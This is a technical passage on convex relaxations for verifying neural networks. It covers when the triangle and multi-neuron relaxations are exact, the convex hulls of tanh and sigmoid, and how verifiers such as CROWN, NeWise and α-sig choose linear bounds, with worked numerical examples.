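Most of the overall gain comes from the 8 × 100 LeakyReLU network. Relaxing groups in every layer usually took too long, but only this method solved all 36 problems on the network with products and softmax. It took 6,485 seconds on average there, while the partial method averaged 54 seconds on the 29 problems it solved. The experiments compare versions of Marabou, so they do not show how the partial method would do against α,β-CROWN.

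### Functions that the triangle cannot bound exactly

A loose bound may result from the choice of network rather than from the function it computes. The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½) from the previous section has the range [0, ½] for x between −1 and 1, but the linear program returned [−¼, ¾]. The network ½ − ReLU(½ − ReLU(x)) computes the same function, and even interval arithmetic gives its exact range. The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0, and the outer one those above ½.

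Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call a relaxation precise for a network if it returns the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. They ask which continuous piecewise-linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute, have at least one network for which the relaxation is precise.

For functions of one variable, the answer depends on the relaxation:

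- With interval arithmetic, every function that only rises or only falls has a precise network, but |x| has none.
- With the triangle, every convex function has one too.
- With a joint hull over all neurons of a layer, every function has one, and a single hidden layer is enough.

The triangle is exact for |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) because the upper bounds on the two neurons add up to the tightest linear upper bound on |x|. On [−1, 1] these bounds are the chords (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to 1, the true maximum. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. In general, the chords of several convex functions of x add up to the chord of their sum. Baader and colleagues leave open whether the triangle is enough for functions of one variable that are neither convex nor monotone.

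Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂), one of the simplest functions of two variables, has a precise triangle relaxation. This is surprising because the maximum is convex and increasing in both inputs, so we can compute its exact range on a box by evaluating it at just the lowest and highest corners.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from a supposedly precise network and a very small box centred on the line x₁ = x₂. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so the box can be placed where each neuron either keeps one phase or changes phase exactly on that line. Inside such a box, a network with one ReLU can replace the whole network without loosening its triangle relaxation. After rescaling, the only candidate is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), but its upper bound on the unit square is 3/2 and the true maximum is 1, so no precise network exists. The result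 holds for every relaxation of a as a function of z alone, because none is tighter than the triangle.

The words "every box" matter because, on the unit square alone, a network can avoid the problem with one more neuron. Let h = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and g = 1 − ReLU(1 − h). The true h never exceeds 1, so g = h on the square, and the linear program returns the exact range [0, 1] for g. If both inputs lie between 0 and ½, the extra neuron is stable and doesn't tighten the bound, so the program's upper bound is ¾, while the true maximum is ½.

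### What joint relaxations restore

A network can compute the maximum of two inputs as x₂ + a, where a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For this network, the hull over a neuron's inputs removes the error on every box. The output is linear in the inputs and the single ReLU output a, so minimising or maximising it over the hull gives the exact answer. On the unit square, for example, the hull includes the constraint a ≤ 1 − x₂, so x₂ + a is at most 1, which is the true maximum.

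*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this to any number of inputs, each between 0 and 1. A relaxation that constrains one ReLU per layer jointly with all of that layer's inputs is exact for the nested maximum. Its bounds stay at 1, where the triangle bounds rose from 1.5 to 1.9 and 2.24.

Mao and colleagues also prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten for a fixed input region so that the joint hull of each layer gives exact bounds. The rewriting clips the output to its true minimum m and maximum M, so a verifier would need to know these bounds first, and Mao and colleagues say it is not practical. Single-neuron relaxations can also be made exact this way. The network M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(h − m)) clips an output h to the same bounds, and even interval arithmetic gives it the exact range [m, M]. Mao and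 colleagues claim that single-neuron relaxations cannot do this, citing the theorem about the maximum, but that theorem requires exactness on every box, not just on one fixed region. The nested maximum is better evidence for the advantage of joint relaxations, since it doesn't require knowing the output bounds in advance.

For a network as it stands, joint relaxations can still be loose. Mao and colleagues give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLU outputs:

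- a₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- a₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

Later layers compute y = |a₁ − 1| + |a₂ − 1|. The network can produce (a₁, a₂) = (2, 0) and (0, 2), but when a₁ and a₂ are both positive, their sum is at most 1, so the true minimum of y is 1. The convex hull of the possible values of (a₁, a₂) also contains (1, 1), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), where y = 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude this point, even if it considers all the neurons in the layer together. Multiplying y by a large enough constant makes the error as large as we like.

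Relaxing several layers jointly does not remove the looseness in general. Taking the joint hull of all layers gives an exact relaxation, but computing that hull is at least as hard as the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that if the relaxation considers only a fixed fraction of the layers jointly, even 99%, its error can still be arbitrarily large on some networks. They split an example like the one above into two halves and insert enough layers between them, each passing its input through unchanged, that no joint hull spans both halves. The same limit holds for sigmoid and tanh networks, so this kind of looseness does not distinguish ReLU from smooth activations.

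Splitting restores exactness for ReLU, and joint relaxations can reduce the number of parts needed. With single-neuron relaxations, Mao and colleagues count a part as finished only when all its neurons are stable. With the joint hull of each layer, a part is finished once its set of possible values is convex at every layer, which may happen while some neurons are still unstable. In the worst case over all splitting orders, the joint hull never needs more parts than single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. However, each part takes longer with joint hulls. Proving a positive margin usually takes fewer parts than computing exact bounds.

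## The convex hull of tanh and sigmoid on an interval

For ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, the lower edge of the convex hull is the greatest convex function below the graph, and the upper edge is the smallest concave function above it. The triangle relaxation has straight edges because the ReLU graph has straight pieces. For tanh and sigmoid, an edge can be partly straight and partly curved, and l and u determine where the two parts meet.

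We write σ for the activation function. Both tanh and sigmoid change from convex to concave at zero, their inflection point. We only need to work out the hull for tanh, because the hull of sigmoid on [l, u] is the hull of tanh on [l/2, u/2], stretched to twice its width, halved in height and moved up by ½.

### Intervals on one side of zero

If u ≤ 0, the whole arc is convex, so the lower edge is the curve itself and the upper edge is the chord between the endpoints. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, state the same rule for every convex activation, including ReLU.

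If l ≥ 0, the arc is concave, so the chord is the lower edge of the hull and the curve is the upper edge. On [1, 3], for example, the hull of tanh lies above the chord from (1, 0.762) to (3, 0.995) and below the curve.

### Intervals that cross zero

When l < 0 < u, the curve cannot be the whole upper edge, because it is not concave to the left of zero. Picture a string stretched over the graph from its left endpoint to its right endpoint. The string leaves (l, σ(l)) in a straight line, touches the curve at some point t to the right of zero, and follows the curve from there to u. Where it touches, the line and the curve have the same slope, which gives the tangent equation

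σ'(t)(t − l) = σ(t) − σ(l).

The left side is how far a line with slope σ'(t) rises between l and t, and the right side is how far the curve rises.

Let F(t) be the left side of the equation minus the right side. F(0) is positive because σ is steepest at zero, so σ rises less between l and 0 than a line with slope σ'(0) would. The derivative of F is σ''(t)(t − l), which is negative for t > 0, so F is decreasing there and the equation has at most one positive solution. If F(u) < 0, the touching point lies between 0 and u. If F(u) ≥ 0, there is no touching point before u, and the upper edge is the chord between the endpoints.

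The resulting edge is concave, since its slope is constant up to t and decreases afterwards. It also never falls below the graph. Between 0 and t, the graph is concave, so its tangent at t lies above it. Between l and 0, the graph is convex and is no higher than the line at either end, so it cannot rise above the line in between. No smaller concave function stays at or above the graph, because a concave function that does so at l and t is also at or above the segment joining those two points.

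The lower edge is the mirror image. It follows the curve from l to a point s ≤ 0 and then runs straight to (u, σ(u)), where s satisfies σ'(s)(u − s) = σ(u) − σ(s). If this equation has no solution between l and 0, the lower edge is the chord. At most one edge is the chord, because if both were, σ would be linear on [l, u].

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, use the same construction for sigmoid, but their printed test for the chord case mistakenly compares the endpoints of the interval instead of the values of σ at those endpoints. Read literally, the test requires a slope of at least 1, but the slope of sigmoid never exceeds ¼. The correct condition for the upper edge is σ'(u)(u − l) ≥ σ(u) − σ(l).

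ReLU follows the same pattern as tanh. Carrasco and Muñoz (2024), in *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks*, observe that for every convex, concave or S-shaped activation, the upper edge on any interval is a straight segment up to a point they call the tie point, and the function itself after that. For an unstable ReLU the tie point is u, so the segment is the whole chord. Their definition of S-shaped does not require differentiability, so it also covers functions with a corner.

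They also apply their method to SiLU, z·sigmoid(z), which they describe as concave and then convex. SiLU becomes concave again beyond about z = 2.4, so that description does not hold on intervals that contain both −2.4 and 2.4.

### tanh on [−1, 1]

For l = −1, the tangent equation is (1 − tanh²(t))(t + 1) = tanh(t) + 0.7616. It has no solution in closed form, but bisection finds one quickly because F only falls:

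| t | F(t) |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | −0.044 |
| 0.45 | 0.008 |
| 0.46 | −0.002 |
| 0.4583 | 0.000 |

The upper edge is therefore a straight line with slope 0.816 from (−1, −0.762) to (0.458, 0.429), and then follows the tanh curve to (1, 0.762). By symmetry, the lower edge follows the curve from −1 to −0.458 and then a straight line with the same slope to (1, 0.762). If l stays at −1 and u is 0.458 or less, the upper edge is the chord. On [−1, 0.4], for instance, the upper edge is straight, while the lower edge follows the curve as far as about −0.2.

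A verifier has to solve this equation for every neuron whose interval crosses zero. Chevalier and colleagues approximate the sigmoid near the current guess with a parabola, find the tangent point with the quadratic formula, and repeat from that new guess. They report that this converges in fewer steps than Newton's method, with a similar amount of computation per step. The equations for different neurons are independent, so the verifier can solve them in parallel.

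### Surrounding the hull with tangents

A linear program cannot represent the hull exactly, because a straight line that stays above a strictly concave arc can touch it at only one point. The hull can be represented exactly in a convex program, which can include constraints of the form a ≤ g(z) for any concave g, such as the hull's upper edge.

Doubling the number of tangents divides the linear program's error in approximating the convex hull by about four. If |σ''| is at most M, the tangent at p is at most M(z − p)²/2 away from the curve at z. If the points of tangency are spaced h apart, every z on the arc is within h/2 of one of them, so the error is at most Mh²/8.

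For tanh on [−1, 1], the curved part of the hull's upper edge runs from 0.458 to 1. The straight part lies on the tangent at 0.458. Adding the tangent at 1 leaves an error of at most 0.026. A third tangent at the midpoint of the curved part reduces this to 0.007, and five evenly spaced tangents bring it below 0.002.

For a particular margin, the verifier needs even fewer tangents. Those at the solution of the convex program are enough to give the linear program the same optimum. The verifier does not know this solution in advance, but it can limit the tangents it adds to places where the current solution lies outside the hull, as OptC2V does with its inequalities for ReLU. The solver MAiNGO, which searches for the global minimum of nonconvex problems, also uses linear programs, even though it can compute the curved edges. In *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks*,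 Witte, Lüthje and colleagues (2025) explain that MAiNGO can take tangents at one point in the centre of the current box, or start with one more point than there are variables and add others step by step. They note that most global solvers also replace the curved relaxation with linear constraints.

### Two copies that cancel

A small network shows how the size of the hull leads to an error in the bound. It has one input x between l and u, two hidden neurons with z₁ = z₂ = x, and the output y = a₁ − a₂. Both neurons compute s(x), where s is the activation, so the output is always 0.

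A relaxation that handles each neuron separately drops the constraint a₁ = a₂, so at any given x, a₁ can be on the lower edge while a₂ is on the upper edge. The relaxed minimum of y is therefore the negative of the vertical gap, which is the largest distance between the two edges at the same z. The bound is off by exactly that gap for any activation and any such relaxation.

Wilhelm and colleagues describe a broader version of this fault, called the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic and similar methods treat repeated occurrences of a variable as if they were independent. For tanh on [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.523 on y because it lets the two copies take values at opposite ends of the range. The hull requires both copies to have the same pre-activation, which gives a much tighter bound of −0.109.

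This number comes from the two straight parts, which are parallel and overlap for z between −0.458 and 0.458. The upper one is 0.816z + 0.055 and the lower one is 0.816z − 0.055, so the gap between them is 0.109 throughout this range. Outside it, the gap shrinks towards both ends of the interval. For this network, a linear program with two tangents on each edge gives the same bound as the exact hull. The extra space it allows is near the ends of the interval, where the hull is thinner, so the largest gap doesn't change.

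### How large the gap is

On an interval of width w = u − l where the second derivative keeps one sign and has absolute value at most M, the gap is at most Mw²/8. To prove this for a concave arc, let g be the height of the curve above its chord, so g is zero at l and u. The parabola M(z − l)(u − z)/2 is also zero at both ends, and its second derivative is −M, which is no greater than that of g. The parabola minus g is therefore concave and zero at both ends, so it is never negative. This means g is at most the parabola's maximum, which is Mw²/8 at the middle of the interval.

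For tanh, M is never more than 4/(3√3), about 0.77, which it reaches near z = ±0.66. For sigmoid, the corresponding limit is 1/(6√3), about 0.096. On narrow intervals the bound is close to the true gap:

| Interval for tanh | True gap | Mw²/8 |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.25] | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| [1, 3] | 0.092 | 0.320 |

On [1, 3], the formula gives a value more than three times too large because it uses the curvature at z = 1 for the whole interval, although tanh is almost flat near 3.

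If the interval crosses zero, the same argument limits the distance from the curve to each edge separately, so the gap is at most Mw²/4. It is often much smaller. For a short interval [−u, u], tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3, and substituting this into the tangent equation gives t ≈ u/2 and a gap of about u³/6. At u = 0.5 this estimate is 0.021, while the true gap is 0.019.

### Comparison with ReLU

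The triangle's gap is −lu/(u − l), which is always half of ReLU's output range when the interval is centred on zero. The next table compares this gap with that of the tanh hull. Percentages are relative to the output range on that interval.

| Interval for z | Gap for tanh | Gap for ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.019 (2%) | 0.25 (50%) |
| [−1, 1] | 0.109 (7%) | 0.5 (50%) |
| [−5, 5] | 0.958 (48%) | 2.5 (50%) |
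| [−20, 20] | 1.57 (79%) | 10 (50%) |
| [−0.1, 1.9] | 0.289 (27%) | 0.095 (5%) |
| [1, 3] | 0.092 (40%) | 0 |

On [−1, 1], the hull of tanh is far tighter than ReLU's triangle, because tanh is nearly straight around zero, where ReLU has its corner. If we add 0.2 to the output of the cancelling network, the property y > 0 holds with a margin of 0.2. The relaxed minimum is then 0.091 with tanh neurons, which proves the property, but −0.3 with ReLU neurons, which is too low to prove it.

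As the interval widens, the gap for tanh approaches 2, the width of its entire output range. On [−20, 20] the curve already looks almost like a step. The absolute gap is still much smaller than for ReLU, whose output is unbounded. Whether the absolute gap or the gap relative to the output range matters more depends on the weights that follow, and these differ between networks trained with different activations. The table's comparison on equal intervals therefore cannot be used to predict which of two trained networks is easier to verify.

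When the interval lies mostly on one side of zero, tanh instead has the larger gap. On [−0.1, 1.9], its gap is three times as large as ReLU's, and on [1, 3] ReLU is stable and has no gap. A tanh neuron has a gap whenever l < u, because no part of its graph is straight. The error in a ReLU network therefore comes from a few neurons with large gaps, while many have none, whereas every neuron in a tanh network contributes a little.

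The difference is clearest when ε is small and the intervals are narrow. The gap for tanh shrinks at least as fast as the square of the interval's width, whereas the gap for a ReLU interval centred on zero shrinks only in proportion to the width. At a width of 0.1, the gap is below 0.002 for any tanh neuron and 0.025 for the ReLU neuron. As ε shrinks further, the ReLU neurons become stable and their gaps become zero, while the tanh gaps keep shrinking without reaching zero.

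### The hull over a neuron's inputs

The hull described so far bounds a using only the pre-activation z. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed for ReLU that treating a neuron as a function of all its inputs gives a tighter relaxation. Carrasco and Muñoz take the same approach for S-shaped activations, looking for the smallest concave function above σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) on a box of inputs.

They first flip the inputs with negative weights and rescale, so that every weight is positive and every input lies between 0 and 1. The pre-activation then ranges from b, when all inputs are 0, to b plus the sum of the weights. Let t be the tie point of σ on this range. To find the upper limit at a point x, follow the ray that starts at the origin and passes through x:

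- If the pre-activation at x is at least t, the limit is σ(z), the true output.
- If it is below t, but the ray reaches a point with z = t before it leaves the box, the limit is the straight part of the ordinary hull.
- If the ray leaves the box first, it does so on a face where some input equals 1. The limit at x then lies on the straight line between the true output at the origin and the limit at the exit point.

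The last rule makes the method recursive. Finding the limit at the exit point is the same problem with one input fewer, because the input that equals 1 adds its weight to b. The calculation ends after at most n tie points. Writing out a formula for the whole box could require exponentially many cases, but a verifier can add a new linear inequality using only the limit and its slope at the current solution. The same method gives the lower limit for σ, which follows from the upper limit for −σ(−z) because that function is also S-shaped.

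The recursion gives the same answer for ReLU as before. For a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the unit square, the tie point is t = 1, and only the ray along the diagonal reaches it. Every other ray leaves through a side of the square. When x₁ > x₂, that side is x₁ = 1, where the neuron outputs x₂, so the upper bound is x₁ · (x₂/x₁) = x₂. When x₁ < x₂, the side is x₂ = 1 and the upper bound is x₁, so a ≤ min(x₁, x₂) on the whole square.

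For a curved case, Carrasco and Muñoz use a sigmoid neuron with z = 10x₁ + 5x₂ − 10 on the unit square. Here z lies between −10 and 5, and the tie point is about 2.44. The ordinary hull has a straight upper edge with slope 0.074, aimed at that point:

| Corner | z | True output | Limit from the ordinary hull | Limit from the hull over the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −5 | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
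| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

At both corners, the ordinary hull averages the output at the origin with the output at z = 2.44, but the ray through the corner leaves the box before z reaches 2.44. The improvement is smaller elsewhere. Averaged over the whole square, the true output is 0.281, the ordinary limit is 0.562 and the new limit is 0.522, so the new hull removes 14% of the excess. In an example with three inputs, it removes 30%.

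### Does the tighter hull improve the bounds?

Carrasco and Muñoz tested whether the tighter hull gives better values of l and u in deeper layers. They trained six small networks on MNIST, with five or six hidden layers, most of them five neurons wide. They allowed any image as input, which is a much larger set than in a robustness problem. For each bound, they added violated inequalities to a linear program in up to 20 rounds, taking them from the ordinary hull in one version and from the hull over the inputs in the other.

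Two of their activations are variants of ReLU. ELU, which equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 otherwise, is convex. SELU is a rescaled ELU with a steeper left side, which makes it S-shaped with a corner at zero. The table shows the average improvement over the initial bounds in the last hidden layer of the networks with five hidden layers.

| Activation | Bound | Ordinary hull | Hull over the inputs |
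|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Lower | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| Sigmoid | Upper | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| SELU | Lower | 69.0% | 84.8% |
| SELU | Upper | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| ELU | Lower | 34.4% | 58.7% |
| ELU | Upper | 56.5% | 75.4% |

The tighter hull helped considerably with SELU and ELU but hardly at all with sigmoid, where the largest gain in any reported layer was 2.8 percentage points. Carrasco and Muñoz think this is because sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1, so a better bound on z does little to improve the bounds passed to the next layer. They do not know whether this is the only reason.

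Witte and colleagues tested the same hull for tanh in MAiNGO. They mainly minimized the output of networks trained on a function of two inputs with several local minima. With one hidden layer, the hull over the inputs was visibly tighter than the ordinary one, especially at the corners of the input box. With three hidden layers, the two relaxations differed by less than 1% over the full box. Bounds widen with depth, and on wide intervals both relaxations become nearly flat. The difference reappeared on a much smaller box, like those a search reaches after many splits.

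In the tested implementation, the tighter hull slightly reduced the number of search steps as networks became deeper, but it took more computing time at every network size. Each neuron can require as many tie points as it has inputs. In tests on three engineering problems, the two hulls performed about equally for a fermentation process. For a compressor plant, the tighter hull needed roughly 39% more time and 26% more steps. For an energy storage system, it needed 2.55% fewer steps but 2.48% more time.

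Better values of l and u helped more than the better hull. MAiNGO can tighten the bounds inside the network using slopes of the relaxation, and for the deepest network this reduced both time and steps by up to two orders of magnitude. With this option on, the ordinary hull became the tighter of the two. It depends on l and u, so it shrinks whenever they improve, while the hull over the inputs uses only the range of each input and not the tighter bounds found for their weighted sum. Both sets of inequalities are valid, so a verifier could also impose them together, but this would make the linear program larger.

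## Choosing straight-line bounds for tanh and sigmoid

The fastest verifiers bound each smooth activation with one lower line and one upper line, instead of surrounding its hull with many tangents. They substitute these lines backwards through the network, as CROWN does for ReLU, until only the inputs remain. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under mild conditions, this gives the same bound as a linear program with the same two lines per neuron, and is much faster. The bound depends on which two lines the verifier picks for each neuron.

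### One tanh neuron, step by step

Take an input x between −1 and 1, a neuron with z = x and a = tanh(z), and the margin y = a − x/2 + 0.3, where −x/2 stands for the rest of the network. The true minimum of y is 0.034, at x = −0.881, so the margin is always positive. To prove this, the verifier works backwards from y:

1. The coefficient of a is positive, so a small a lowers the margin and the verifier needs a lower line, a ≥ αz + β. If the coefficient were negative, it would need an upper line.
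2. Replacing a by the line gives y ≥ αz + β − x/2 + 0.3.
3. Replacing z by x gives y ≥ (α − ½)x + β + 0.3.
4. The smallest value of the right side for x between −1 and 1 is β + 0.3 − |α − ½|.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the first three steps for every layer, as in the backward pass for ReLU, and adds the intercept terms to a running constant.

Here are four valid lower lines for tanh on [−1, 1]:

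| Lower line | Slope α | Intercept β | Area between line and curve | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent at the left endpoint | 0.420 | −0.342 | 0.683 | −0.122 |
| Through the right endpoint, touching at −0.458 | 0.816 | −0.055 | 0.109 | −0.071 |
| Parallel to the chord, touching at −0.534 | 0.762 | −0.082 | 0.163 | −0.043 |
| Tangent at −0.881 | 0.500 | −0.266 | 0.533 | 0.034 |

Only the last line proves the property, and its bound is exact. The area between it and the curve is almost five times that of the second line, which has the smallest such area of all valid lower lines. But the last line's slope of ½ cancels the term −x/2, so its bound is the same for every x. With the second line, a slope of 0.316 remains, and the minimum moves to x = −1, where that line is 0.109 below the curve.

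### Which lines are valid

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is fixed, and the verifier can set the lower line's slope α to any value between 0 and 1, whatever l and u are.

On an interval such as [−1, 1], both bounding lines for tanh can touch the curve at a range of points, and the intercept changes with the slope. The upper line may touch the curve anywhere from 0.458, where the straight part of the hull ends, to 1, so its slope lies between 0.420 and 0.816. A tangent further to the left is invalid because it falls below part of the curve and excludes outputs that the neuron can produce. For example, the tangent at 0.2 has height −0.956 at z = −1, where the curve is at −0.762. The limits on the slope depend on l and u, so the verifier must recompute them for each neuron and whenever l or u changes.

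When the chord is one edge of the hull, only the other line can vary. On [1, 3], for example, the chord is the lower line, and the upper line can be the tangent at any point between 1 and 3.

Which two lines are best depends on where the margin is smallest, and the verifier doesn't know this when it chooses them.

### Fixed rules

Most verifiers have used a fixed rule that looks only at l and u. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, describe the rules of several tools. For the upper line on an interval like [1, 3], the main options are:

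- **Parallel lines.** DeepCert uses the tangent with the same slope as the chord. The distance between the two lines is then the same everywhere and equals the vertical gap of the hull, 0.092 on this interval. Any other upper line is further from the chord somewhere.
- **Tangent at the midpoint.** CROWN and VeriNet use this line, which has the least area between itself and the curve.
- **Tangent at the endpoint.** NeWise, the tool of Zhang and colleagues, uses the tangent at u for the upper line and, where the lower line can rotate, the tangent at l for the lower line. Neither line then overstates the neuron's output range.

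The area under a straight line is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint, so the upper line with the least area under it is the one that is lowest at the midpoint. On [1, 3] this is the tangent at 2. On [−1, 1] the tangent at the midpoint would cross the curve, so the best upper line is instead the one through the left endpoint that touches the curve at 0.458.

The heights of the three lines on [1, 3] show what each rule gives up:

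| Upper line | Height at z = 1 | Height at z = 2 | Height at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel to the chord | 0.854 | 0.971 | 1.087 |
| Tangent at the midpoint | 0.893 | 0.964 | 1.035 |
| Tangent at the right endpoint | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| The curve itself | 0.762 | 0.964 | 0.995 |

Each line is the lowest of the three at one of these points. The line that gives the best margin depends on the value of z at the worst input, which a rule based only on l and u cannot take into account.

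Zhang and colleagues compared DeepCert, VeriNet and a third tool, RobustVerifier, on 20 sigmoid networks. For 100 images per network, they computed the certified radius, the largest ε at which the tool can prove robustness. VeriNet had the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. The averages for VeriNet and DeepCert differed by less than 3% on every network, as expected, since both tools use the line of least area on intervals like [−1, 1] and choose different bounds only when one of the lines is the chord.

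### Two neurons that need different rules

A small example from Zhang and colleagues shows that even using one rule to choose the bounds for the whole network can be a mistake. Its numbers fit the sigmoid network y = 7·sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) − sigmoid(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Both pre-activations lie between −2 and 2. The true minimum is 0.334, at x₁ = x₂ = −1.

| Line for the first neuron | Line for the second neuron | Published lower bound | Without rounding |
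|---|---|---|---|
| Least area | Least area | −0.079 | −0.075 |
| Tangent at −2 | Tangent at 2 | 0.177 | 0.164 |
| Tangent at −2 | Least area | 0.307 | 0.307 |

The lines of least area are much closer to the curve than the endpoint tangents, but they don't prove that y is positive. At the worst input, z₁ = −2 and z₂ = 0. The best lower line for the first neuron is therefore the tangent at −2, which is exact there. The best upper line for the second is the line of least area, which is as low as possible at the middle of the interval. No other lines can improve on 0.307, because at this input no valid lower line is above the curve and no valid upper line is below the hull.

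The second row also contains a rounding error, because the published value of 0.177 comes from slopes and intercepts cut to three decimals. The lower line becomes 0.104z + 0.329, which at z = −2 is 0.121, slightly above the curve's 0.119, so it is no longer a valid lower bound. This is harmless in a worked example, but a verifier that made such an error could report a false proof. The verifier can avoid this by moving each computed tangent away from the curve by a little more than the largest possible rounding error.

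### Tightness for the neuron and for the network

Because closeness to the curve is an unreliable guide, Zhang and colleagues define tightness at the network's output. A choice of lines is network-wise tightest if no other choice gives a higher lower bound or a smaller upper bound on any of the network's scores. Neuron-wise tightness compares lines at a single neuron. In their version, the upper line must pass through the curve at u and the lower line through the curve at l, and each must leave the least area between itself and the curve among the lines that do so. This neuron-wise definition leads to the endpoint tangents of NeWise.

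Finding the lines that give the tightest bound for the whole network means optimising all slopes and intercepts at once. With one hidden layer, this problem is convex because the inputs alone determine l and u and, for any fixed input, the bound is linear in the slopes and intercepts. Gradient steps can therefore find the best lines, as in the third row of the table above. With more layers, the slopes of successive layers multiply each other, and the lines in one layer also change l and u in the next, so the problem is no longer convex. Zhang and colleagues know of no efficient way to solve it.

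They prove that their neuron-wise rule is network-wise tightest under two conditions:

- Each input has weights of the same sign to all neurons in the first layer.
- All weights in later layers are nonnegative.

Under these conditions, raising an input either raises every pre-activation in the network or lowers every one. All neurons therefore reach their lowest values at the same corner of the input box. The lower line of each first-layer neuron equals the curve at z = l, so it gives the neuron's true lowest output. Because the next layer's weights are nonnegative, these outputs give its true lowest pre-activations, and the argument repeats up to the scores. The upper lines work the same way at the opposite corner.

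For ReLU, nonnegative weights after the first layer are enough to make the linear program's minimum exact, because ReLU is convex. For sigmoid, the condition on the first layer is also necessary. For example, sigmoid(x) + sigmoid(−x) is always 1, but on [−2, 2] the best straight-line lower bounds only guarantee that it is at least 0.945.

The theorem has limited use, because interval arithmetic gives exactly the same score ranges for these networks, and so does running the network on the two corners. The comparison between scores remains loose because the true class has its lowest score at one corner and the rival has its highest at the other.

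The experiments are consistent with the theorem. On 22 sigmoid networks trained with only nonnegative weights, NeWise always had the largest average certified radius, between 2.5% and 61% above the best competitor. But requiring nonnegative weights makes the networks less accurate, at about 40% on CIFAR-10. The paper's headline improvement of 251.28% is in the standard deviation of the certified radii across images, which was 0.0027 against 0.0008 on a tanh network. Zhang and colleagues treat a larger spread as a sign that the method responds better to individual images, but it doesn't measure how much larger the certified radius is on average.

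On networks with ordinary mixed weights, the results depend on the architecture. NeWise had the largest average radius on all 11 convolutional networks, leading by less than 6% on ten of them and by 35% on the other. On the nine fully connected networks, its average radius was between 7% and 12% below the best competitor's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be closer to monotone because their neurons share weights. For fully connected networks, they say nobody can generally predict which rule will do best.

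### Tuning two numbers for the whole network

If no fixed rule is reliable, the verifier can search for lines that suit the problem. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reduces this search to two numbers that all neurons share. These are a starting position for the tangent point, between 0.01 and 2 for upper lines, and a factor between 1.01 and 3. If the tangent at the starting position isn't valid for a neuron, the method multiplies the position by the factor until the line is valid, so neurons with different intervals can have different tangents. Lower lines use the mirrored procedure on the negative side.

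A tool called SMAC chooses the two numbers. It fits a statistical model to the bounds found so far, uses the model to pick a promising new pair, and computes the network's bound with that pair. König and colleagues gave it 150 trials for each image.

The baseline was CROWN, which finds its tangent points by binary search. For sigmoid networks, it also optimised its slopes as α-CROWN does, but this option was not available for tanh. The test covered four networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, each at four values of ε, with 100 images per setting.

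The average lower bound improved by 25% across the 16 settings, but the number of certified images rose only from 252 to 260, and most settings gained none. One setting, a convolutional sigmoid network at ε = 0.0313, had a large influence on the average. Its mean bound rose from −15.611 to −5.506, which König and colleagues count as a 184% improvement because they divide the change by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives 65%. The new bound is still far below zero, and only one more image in this setting could be certified.

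The number of certified images rose most on a fully connected sigmoid network at ε = 0.0039, from five to eight. The method made almost no difference for convolutional sigmoid networks at the smallest ε. On narrow intervals, the curve is nearly straight, so all valid tangents are similar.

In the setting with the 184% improvement, König and colleagues found that their method's tangent points were much more concentrated around one value than CROWN's. However, the two-neuron example above requires different lines for two neurons with the same interval, which the method cannot provide because it has only two numbers for thousands of neurons.

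### α-sig: one slope per neuron

α-sig, the method of Chevalier and colleagues, gives every sigmoid neuron its own slope α and adjusts all slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLU. To do this, it needs a formula for the intercept of a tangent with a given slope. The slope of sigmoid is α at exactly two points,

z = ±arcosh(1/(2α) − 1),

where arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine. The positive point belongs to the upper line and the negative point to the lower line. The intercept is then β = sigmoid(z) − αz. For α = 0.2, for example, the upper line touches at z = 0.962, where sigmoid is 0.724, so β = 0.531.

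Since β is a smooth function of α, the verifier can compute how the bound on the margin changes with each slope. Before the search starts, it finds the smallest and largest valid slopes for each neuron. For the upper line on an interval where both lines can rotate, the smallest is the curve's slope at u, and the largest is the slope of the line through the left endpoint that is tangent to the curve at another point. After each gradient step, the verifier moves any slope outside these limits back to the nearest limit.

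As with ReLU, changing the slopes in one layer changes the coefficients in earlier layers, and when a coefficient changes sign, the bound must use the other line. α-sig therefore rechecks the signs in every backward pass and uses them to choose between the two intercept formulas.

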